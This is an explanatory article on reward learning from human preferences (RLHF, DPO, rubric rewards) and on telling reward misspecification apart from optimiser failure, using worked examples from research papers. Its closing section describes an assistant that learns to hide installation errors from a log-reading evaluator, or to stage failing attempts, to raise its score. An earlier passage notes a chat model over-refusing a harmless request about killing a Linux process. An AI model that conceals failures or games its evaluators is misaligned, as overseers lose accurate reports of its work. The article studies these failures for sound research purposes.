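# Reward learning failures: when a learned reward misses what people want, and how to tell this from a failure of the optimiser

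## How a policy is trained from human preferences

Reward learning is a method for training an AI system on a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People look at pairs of examples of the system's behaviour and choose the better one in each pair. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward function, which gives any piece of behaviour a score, and then train the system to score well. Researchers developed the modern version on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a common step, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

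A trained system can behave badly because the scores used in training don't match what people wanted, or because training failed to find behaviour that scores well. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of the training steps.

### Policy, reward and return

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a charger on C. The robot's *state* is the square it is on. Its *actions* are to move right, move left or stay put. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, in practice usually a neural network. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at every step. In this example it is −1, unless the step brings the robot to the charger, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run.

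A *discount*, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts in full on the first step, at 90% on the second and at 81% on the third. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards. A robot that starts on A and always moves right gets a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If it stays on A for one step first, it gets −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π).

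Choosing the −1 and the 10 is easy in a corridor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors. A simple formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. Yet people can usually recognise a well-scrambled egg. The *true reward* is the set of scores that would express what people actually want. The *learned reward*, or reward model, written r̂, is the function that engineers fit to people's choices. Every policy therefore has two returns, J(π) under the true reward and Ĵ(π) under the learned one, and only the second is available during training.

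### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Earlier researchers had already trained systems on human comparisons, but on small problems or with features that they coded by hand. Christiano and colleagues carried the idea over to deep neural networks. Their reason for learning a reward at all was cost: deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and no one can sit and score all of it. In their experiments people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward scored the rest. The work goes round in a loop:

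1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the computer records what happens. At the outset the policy is untrained and its behaviour is close to random.
2. A person sees two clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out.
3. The program adjusts the reward model until its scores account for the choices made so far.
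4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent answers when they compared outputs than when they scored them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same experience with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

Step 3 needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Add up the learned rewards of all the steps in clip A and call the total R(A), and do the same for clip B. The chance that a person prefers A is then

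P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

With totals of 2 and 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) turns the formula into σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The probability therefore depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, comparisons can never determine the zero point of a reward, and engineers have to set it by convention.

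Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In practice the program minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all recorded pairs:

loss(r̂) = − Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

In the example, a person who picks A adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. A person who picks B adds −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the next update moves the two totals closer together. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

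Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and keeps the prediction below 95%, however large the gap in reward. People's choices can be wrong in non-random ways too. Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data and averaged the results.

Returning to step 1 matters because a policy in training soon behaves in ways that the early clips did not show. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys.

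With this loop, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave more mixed results. The best-known demonstration used a task with no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

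Later studies of robots and games changed this procedure. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the policy to imitate an expert player, so that the early clips would be worth comparing. They then collected up to 6,800 labels on clips of 25 steps. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) worked with robot arms that reach for a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch. They compared *trajectories*, which are records of complete runs, and in their main experiments they made the whole dataset in advance instead of adding to it as the policy trained.

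### From clips to answers

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, a word or piece of a word. People compare whole answers to the same prompt. The reward model is normally a language model too, with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt x and an answer y. If y₁ is the answer that the person preferred and y₂ the other, the loss for the pair is

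− log σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))

which is the formula for clips with answers in their place. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set it up, the reward model scores only the finished text and the discount is 1, so the learned reward of an answer is simply its score.

Researchers have asked people for their preferences in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. Stiennon and colleagues showed two summaries of a Reddit post and collected more than 64,000 comparisons. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

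InstructGPT also shows the usual order of training. Contractors first wrote example answers, and engineers trained a pretrained language model to imitate them. The engineers then fitted the reward model to the rankings. Last, they trained the imitating model on the learned reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They could repeat the last two stages, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only to imitate. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training made no visible difference when people judged the style of a text, but for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time.

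### The KL penalty

Simulated robots often start from an untrained policy, and there is no reason to stay near it. A language model starts out with fluent text and a good deal of knowledge, which further training can destroy. The usual objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first part is the average learned reward of the answers that the policy π writes. In the second, π₀ is the *starting model*, from which reinforcement learning begins, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It can be estimated by sampling many answers from π, dividing the probability that π gives each answer by the probability that π₀ gives it, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If the starting model writes an answer 1% of the time and the trained policy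 writes it 10% of the time, the logarithm for that answer is about 2.3.

The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the starting policy. At β = 0.1 the answer in the example loses 0.23 from its score, and at β = 1 it loses 2.3. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r̂/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this exact formula in its analysis. When β is small, even a modest difference in learned reward can make the policy give one answer almost every time. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with learned rewards of 2 and 1, the best policy at β = 1 gives the first answer 73% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. This rises to 88% at β = 0.5 and above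 99.99% at β = 0.1.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep some variety in the answers and to keep them similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had their labellers judge style, so they also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but no separate reward model. It treats β · log(π/π₀) as the reward of an answer and fits the policy itself to the comparisons. The method still has a reward, but it is implicit in the policy.

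### Why experiments use a known reward

When the labels come from people, researchers can't compare the learned reward with the true one because they don't know the true one. To check a learned reward, they therefore start with a task whose reward they know and hide that reward from the training program. A simulated labeller uses the hidden reward to answer the comparisons, producing *synthetic labels*, and the researchers use the same reward to score the final policy. Synthetic labels are also cheap, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times with one thing changed.

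Atari games suit simulated labellers well because the game score can serve as the true reward. Tien and colleagues used a predefined formula as the true reward for their robot arms. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead sampled choices from the Bradley–Terry model, so given clips with true rewards of 2 and 1, their labeller would pick the worse one 27% of the time.

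Text has no game score, so Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human with a program that rates the sentiment of product reviews. They found that 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices gave nearly as good a policy as training on the program's ratings directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs, in one version without errors and in another with Bradley–Terry noise.

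A gold model is also a learned reward, so these experiments measure how well one model recovers another and cannot show whether the gold model matches human preferences. A simulated labeller also leaves out most of the problems with real ones, such as contractors who judge the same task inconsistently. On the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot on which people did better than the simulation, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

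### What has joined human comparisons by 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward for language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists written rubrics and answers that a program can check. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports suggest that rubrics, judgments by language models and programmed checks all have a place in large-scale training.

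Checkable answers come mostly from mathematics and programming. The training program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against unit tests, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes. This reward doesn't have to be learned from data, but it can still be an approximation of what people want, because a correct answer may be badly explained and code may pass its tests but fail elsewhere.

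A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers in medicine and science. Another language model, the AI judge, then decides which criteria an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical way to compute a score from these decisions, which is to add the weights of the good features present and the faults absent, then divide by the total weight. If a rubric has an essential point of weight 3, a minor point of weight 1 and a fault of weight 2, an answer that makes only the essential point and avoids the fault scores (3 + 2) / 6 = 0.83.

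A rubric reward relies on a trained model for its verdicts, and its criteria are only somebody's attempt to list what a good answer needs, even though it looks more like a formula than a learned reward does. The same paper calls the result a proxy objective. Some rubric rewards are fully learned. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them both learn from pairwise preferences, the same kind of data that Christiano and colleagues collected with video clips.

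## Two places the process can fail

Whether a reward comes from comparisons, a rubric or an AI judge, training searches for behaviour that scores well on it. If people dislike the result, the scores may have been wrong, the search may have been poor, or both may be true. Simple arithmetic can separate these errors, but it requires the true reward, so it is exact only in artificial experiments.

### Splitting the loss

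Let π\* be the policy with the highest true return, π̂\* the policy with the highest learned return, and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. The regret of π̂ is J(π\*) − J(π̂), the true return that people lose by getting π̂ instead of the best policy. Subtracting J(π̂\*) and adding it back changes nothing, so

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − J(π̂\*)] + [J(π̂\*) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the loss from using the wrong reward. It would remain even with a perfect optimiser, and it can't be negative because no policy beats π\* on the true reward. The second bracket is the effect of imperfect optimisation. It can be negative because π̂\* is only the best policy according to the learned reward, and a policy that scores lower on that reward may be better for people.

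Suppose a system can bring about one of three outcomes. People value A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0, but the learned reward gives A 5, B 6 and C 9. A perfect optimiser always picks C, so people lose 10 compared with always getting A. A half-trained policy that picks each outcome a third of the time has a true return of (10 + 8 + 0) / 3 = 6, so people lose only 4. That loss is the sum of 10 from the wrong reward and 0 − 6 = −6 from imperfect optimisation. Weak optimisation is hiding a bad reward, and better optimisation will make the results worse for people. If training continues until the policy picks C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the learned return rises from 6.67 to 8.65 while the true return falls from 6 to 0.9.

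That −6 doesn't mean the optimiser did its job well. Its job was to raise the learned return, where the half-trained policy gets 6.67 out of a possible 9 and so falls short by 2.33. This shortfall, Ĵ(π̂\*) − Ĵ(π̂), is never negative, and an optimisation failure is a case where it is large. Shi and colleagues use it in an upper limit on regret:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [Ĵ(π̂\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

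The loss is at most the sum of the optimiser's shortfall, the amount by which the learned reward undervalues the best behaviour, and the amount by which it overvalues the behaviour that the trained policy produces. (Shi and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from all the returns, which leaves the form of the inequality unchanged.) For the half-trained policy, this limit is 2.33 + 5 + 0.67 = 8, and the actual loss is 4. For the fully trained policy, the limit is 0 + 5 + 9 = 14, and the actual loss is 10. Further training removed the shortfall of 2.33 but raised the overvaluation from 0.67 to 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the same effect in language models. Even when a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, optimisation can concentrate on answers that the model scores far too high.

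### Four combinations

For comparison, take a sound reward model that gives A 9, B 8 and C 3. The numbers aren't the true ones, but the order is right and C is a long way behind. Each reward can meet an optimiser that succeeds or one that fails:

| Learned reward | Optimisation | Behaviour | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Succeeds | Always A | 9 | 10 |
| Sound | Fails | A, B and C equally often | 6.67 | 6 |
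| Unsound | Succeeds | Always C | 9 | 0 |
| Unsound | Fails | A, B and C equally often | 6.67 | 6 |

Outside an experiment, an observer sees the behaviour and the learned return, but not the true return. When optimisation succeeds, the learned return is 9 with either reward, so the observer has to recognise from the behaviour that C is bad. That is easy if C is a robot falling over, but harder if C is a confident answer with a subtle mistake.

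When optimisation fails, the policy trained on the sound reward and the one trained on the unsound reward behave the same. Both pick the three outcomes equally often and have a learned return of 6.67. They need opposite treatment, because more training raises the true return from 6 to 10 under the sound reward but lowers it from 6 to 0 under the unsound one. An optimiser that gets stuck on B under the unsound reward has a learned return of only 6 but a true return of 8, so an observer might take it for a success.

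A learned return of 6.67 also has no meaning by itself, because in a real task nobody knows that the maximum is 9, and the zero point of a learned reward is only a convention. A training curve that has levelled off doesn't rule out a failure of the optimiser either. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) also gives optimisation a separate term in its account of regret, but measures it against a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer improve the training objective. A policy stuck on a mediocre strategy would have no optimisation error by that measure, even if a much better strategy existed.

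Engineers often rely on the learned return anyway. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe a common assumption that the model is improving as long as the reward is rising. They add that developers use extra computing power to look for stable runs in which it does rise. This search favours successful optimisation but not a sound reward, and they argue that it makes a mismatch between score and quality more likely. The reward models they discuss typically agreed with at most 60–75% of the human choices in held-out data, although some of the disagreement may come from people disagreeing with each other.

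### Watching a trained policy

Earlier work on reward learning usually checked a learned reward by training a policy on it and seeing what the policy did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. The method takes a lot of computation, because every check needs a full round of reinforcement learning. If the policy behaves badly, the method also can't show whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault.

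*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two sources of error are hard to separate even when researchers can score the trained policy on the true reward. In the three-outcome example, both half-trained policies have a regret of 4. The learned reward contributes 0 and incomplete optimisation contributes 4 when the reward is sound, compared with 10 and −6 when it is unsound. The final policy's true return gives only the total. To split it, a researcher also needs J(π̂\*), the true return of a policy that fully optimises the learned reward, and the optimiser may have failed to find that policy.

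The method gives a false alarm when the reward is right but the optimiser fails. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative, because a good reward fails the test. In the corridor example, a robot that never reaches the charger during training does not learn about the reward of 10 there, even if that reward matches what people want. Someone who blames the reward may collect thousands of new comparisons when the robot only needed to explore more.

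In the opposite case, a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour, which gives false reassurance. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. A policy trained on it goes to A. If A is later out of reach, the policy goes to C, the worst place available. With true values of 10, 8 and 0 as before, the same reward leads to zero regret while A is open and a regret of 8 once A is closed, because the policy gets 0 at C when it could have got 8 at B. Regret depends on both the reward and the environment, and the rollout method measures it only in the environment where the test takes place.

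Gleave and colleagues built a slightly richer version on a grid of nine squares. Two rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy if every move takes the robot where it intends to go. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff changes. The robot then takes the top row, with a penalty of 1, to avoid slipping from the middle row into a drop with a penalty of 4. Watching policies on the dry grid would suggest that the two rewards are equivalent. EPIC distance, which the same paper proposes for comparing rewards without training a policy, distinguishes them.

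Any unusual request puts a language model in a new situation. Lambert and Calandra mention a Llama 2 chat model that refused to say how to kill a Linux process, apparently because it mistook the process for a living creature. A test on ordinary requests could easily have missed this. The refusal alone doesn't identify the cause. Lambert and Calandra suspect that reward models score safety warnings and similar phrases too highly, which the optimiser then exploits. But a policy trained on a sound reward can also apply the wrong lesson in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

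### A reward that works with its own optimiser

One might object that people use the policy and never see the reward. If the policy behaves well where it is deployed, it shouldn't matter how the reward model would have scored behaviour that never occurs. On this view, only the total regret matters, and dividing it between reward learning and optimisation has no practical use.

An experiment by Gleave and colleagues gives this objection some support but also shows its limits. In their simulated maze, a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better. Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19. Two of the learned rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations. The policies AIRL trained alongside these rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about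 as well as policies trained on the true reward, so both rewards were good enough by the objection's standard.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, and these policies averaged −27.3 and −30.7. AIRL had probably produced rewards that were reasonable along the routes its own policy took. A new policy starts elsewhere and tries other routes, where AIRL had not corrected the rewards.

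New policies can perform poorly even when the learned reward is right, because a correct reward can still be hard to optimise. Two other results make this explanation unlikely here. The same training worked on a reward learned from preference comparisons, where new policies averaged −5.57, so the maze was not too hard. The AIRL rewards were also about ten times as far from the true reward, measured by EPIC distance, as the rewards that trained well.

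So the objection holds only for someone who plans to use one particular policy in one particular maze and never train again, not for anyone who reuses the reward with a larger model, a different random seed or a longer run. Similarly, the bad reward in the three-outcome example "worked" only while the optimiser was weak. Training a fresh policy on a frozen reward has since become a test called relearning. The maze result shows that a reward can depend on the policy it was trained with, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It comes from one simple task and a method that learns from demonstrations, and the reward learned from comparisons passed the same test.

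### Methods that fit no separate reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) seems to be a more serious problem for the distinction between reward failures and optimiser failures. It fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so it is hard to see how the reward could be wrong while the optimiser is right.

The implicit reward of a policy π is β · log(π/π₀). Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, π₀ · exp(reward/β), gives back π, so every policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward. For example, suppose two answers start at 50% each and DPO at β = 1 moves them to 73% and 27%. Their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, a gap of 1, and a perfect optimiser given that gap would also have chosen 73% and 27%.

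The optimiser's shortfall is therefore zero by construction, and all of the regret comes from the wrong reward. Accordingly, the bound that Shi and colleagues derive for DPO has no optimisation term, only the two terms for errors in the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) similarly treats the final policy of a DPO variant as optimal for an estimated reward, and bounds the loss by the error in the estimated gaps between answers.

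Attributing DPO's errors to its implicit reward is to some extent a bookkeeping trick. If an engineer stops a DPO run too early, the natural diagnosis is poor optimisation, but this method counts it as an error in the reward. The split between reward and optimiser failures is therefore less useful for identifying causes in DPO than in two-stage training. It still makes sense to ask whether the implicit reward ranks answers as people do, and sometimes it doesn't, even when the training was flawless.

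Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove this in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, using three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. θ starts at 0, where all three answers are equally likely, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ because people usually prefer the first. This also lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the three answers probabilities of about 67%, 9% and 24%, so training lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.85.

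The example assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model and an exact minimum of the DPO loss, so neither scarce data nor a weak optimiser causes the failure. DPO fails here because a policy with one adjustable number can't express the true reward, so the fit depends on which pairs people happened to compare. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have correctly lowered θ. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would also have raised the average reward, even with the same limited policy. A policy that is too simple distorts the reward under DPO, whereas under RLHF it only limits how well the optimiser can do.

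Real language models have billions of parameters, but the number of possible answers is vastly larger, so the problem doesn't disappear with size. Gopalan and colleagues tried a remedy that gives the implicit reward extra variables during training, so that it can take values the policy alone can't express. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a general preference dataset. Its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam questions was 25% before training, 27% after ordinary DPO and 39% after training with the extra variables. This fits their diagnosis, though a gain in exam accuracy is only indirect evidence about the implicit reward.

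Answers that nobody compared cause a different error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, where one label ranks the first above the second, another ranks the second above the first, and the third is never compared. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever training has changed the probabilities of the first two answers by the same factor. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its probability evenly between those two answers or by putting almost all of it on the third. The researchers also used DPO and two related methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs reached their best quality after a quarter of the data and then declined, as policies do when they overoptimise an explicit reward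 model.

### Where the errors go

The choice between RLHF and DPO would hardly matter if both produced the same errors, only at different stages. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this holds in one idealised case: the two methods arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and all the optimisation is perfect.

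They then tried to reproduce this equality in practice, again by training models to summarise Reddit posts, and couldn't. They trained one group of models on human comparisons with DPO. For the other group, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, and applied DPO to the best and worst of the 25 according to the reward model. Both groups had the same starting model, human data and optimiser. The second group clearly won when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for sampling made almost no difference, so the extra samples were probably not what helped.

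The gap seems to come from the quality of the rewards. An ordinary reward model predicted people's choices on held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model learns to judge better than it learns to write from the same comparisons. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as large ones, which fits this idea. The researchers tested several other explanations and consider this the one with the least evidence against it, but their results come from one task.

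Shi and colleagues work out when RLHF or DPO should do better, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the ideal behaviour, RLHF finds the best policy available and DPO may not, as in the example with 2, 3 and 1. If the policy can express the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't express the true reward, RLHF passes the reward model's error on to the policy, while DPO avoids it. When both are too limited, which method does better depends on the details.

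With little data, DPO can do worse than learning a reward model first, even if both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the true reward. Ignoring constant factors, a reward model can learn this from roughly k · log d comparisons, while DPO needs d. For 1,000 features of which 5 matter, that is about 35 against 1,000. DPO needs more because a policy that writes one token at a time must also learn how each early token affects the chances of a good ending, which can depend on all the features.

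In the researchers' experiments, ordinary reward learning did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000. They expect the case that favours RLHF to be more common in practice, although their largest model had only 774 million parameters.

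## When people's choices misreport what they want

Both RLHF and DPO treat people's comparisons as accurate reports of what they want. With enough data and a flexible enough model, either method can reproduce the choices almost exactly and still miss what people want, because people may choose for reasons that the fitting formula leaves out, or may choose something that doesn't serve them. Random slips mostly average out in a large dataset, but a reward model that fits its labels perfectly will reproduce any consistent errors in them.

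### Judging a clip by its decisions

The usual fitting procedure assumes that people compare the summed rewards of two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people more often judge how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall the clip's regret, which is the same idea as a policy's regret, applied to a few steps.

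The robot in the corridor shows the difference. Suppose there is no discounting, and one clip shows the robot moving from A to B while another shows it moving back. Each step has a reward of −1, so a model based on summed rewards predicts that people will split evenly between the clips, but most people would surely prefer the one in which the robot approaches its charger.

Regret accounts for this preference. The best return available is 10 from B and 9 from A. The *optimal advantage* of an action is its reward plus the best return available after it, minus the best return available before it. For a robot on B that moves left, this is −1 + 9 − 10 = −2. For a robot that moves from A to B, it is −1 + 10 − 9 = 0. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The regrets here are 2 and 0, so the logistic formula predicts that 88% of people will pick the approaching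 robot.

Now suppose that people choose by regret while the program assumes summed reward. The numbers per step that reproduce these choices are the optimal advantages, so the program finds those, and engineers use them as the reward:

| Step | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 |
| Stay on A or B | −1 | −1 |
| B to A | −1 | −2 |
| B to C (charger) | 10 | 0 |

The two columns have the same best policy, although they look very different. Under the advantages, the best step from every square scores 0 and nothing scores more, so a policy gets the highest possible return, 0, by taking the best step each time. Knox and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same in any task where the highest score in every state is 0. The advantages are the true reward after potential shaping, which adds the best return available after the step and subtracts the best return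 available before it. They also make training easier, because the policy doesn't need to look ahead. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward.

The harm arises because the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1.5 to every advantage in the table makes staying on A earn 0.5 per step. A robot can then collect reward forever by never reaching the charger, which ends the run. In a task that is supposed to continue, subtracting a constant can instead teach the policy to end the run to avoid further negative rewards.

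Knox and colleagues predicted the direction of this bias from the highest total that a policy could collect on a loop, a route that returns to its starting state. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, they compared picking the step with the highest fitted number against training on those numbers as rewards. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of them it differed in the predicted direction.

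Adding clips that continue after the end of a run, with a reward of 0 for each empty step, largely determines the constant, but adding more comparisons without such clips does not. In the simulations, these clips moved the highest fitted value in each state towards 0. Larger datasets moved it closer, but it never reached 0.

Even exact advantages are only valid in the environment where people made their choices. Suppose somebody builds a wall between B and the charger, and opens a door to the charger on the left of A. The true reward still leads the robot to the charger. Under the old advantages, moving left from A scores −1, because the robot used to hit a wall there, while moving right from B still scores 0. A policy trained on them would push against the new wall indefinitely.

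This problem mostly doesn't affect current language models. Training treats a whole answer as one step, so it favours the highest-scoring answer whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if engineers added up the scores over a long conversation. The simulations also rely on the assumption that people choose based on regret. An earlier study by Knox and others found that regret fits human choices better than summed reward does, but they don't claim that it describes all human choices.

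Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, infers a reward from what somebody does, so it also needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. One common assumption is that people act optimally; another is that they make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much less reassuring result for this method: a very mild error in the assumption can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their measure of distance ignores potential shaping, so harmless differences like the one in the corridor don't add to the measured error.

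This finding concerns what can happen, not how often it does, and it is about observed behaviour rather than comparisons. Still, it is a reason not to generalise from the mild outcome Knox and colleagues found for one particular mistake. More data from the same person may not reveal such a mistake. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program can't learn both the reward and the rule of behaviour from a single dataset by looking for the simplest combination of the two.

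### Evaluators who see only part of the run

An evaluator can apply the right standard without having all the facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a visible one.

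Say the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks both equally likely will value the run at −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, and the evaluator sees it for what it is. The averages come out as follows:

| Policy | True return | Return as the evaluator sees it |
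|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A reward model that fits this evaluator's choices perfectly will favour hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the policy gets a better score by making the evaluator overestimate how well it did. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive. With these numbers, hiding the errors gets a higher score unless the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6 (83%).

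Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure will value that choice at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA openly has an average return of −2.5, which the evaluator prefers, so training teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant accepts a lower return to correct an evaluator's low opinion.

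In another example, the assistant can install NumPy, a Python library, either quietly, printing only errors, or with a long log. It can also do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, and a failure −1. If the installation is as likely to succeed as to fail, installing quietly is best, with an average value of 2. But a clean log could also mean that the assistant never tried. If the evaluator sees a clean log and thinks the chance of a quiet success is above 30%, the assistant learns to do nothing. Below 30%, it learns to print the long log. It never learns to install quietly, whatever the evaluator believes, because doing nothing produces the same clean log without the risk of a visible error.

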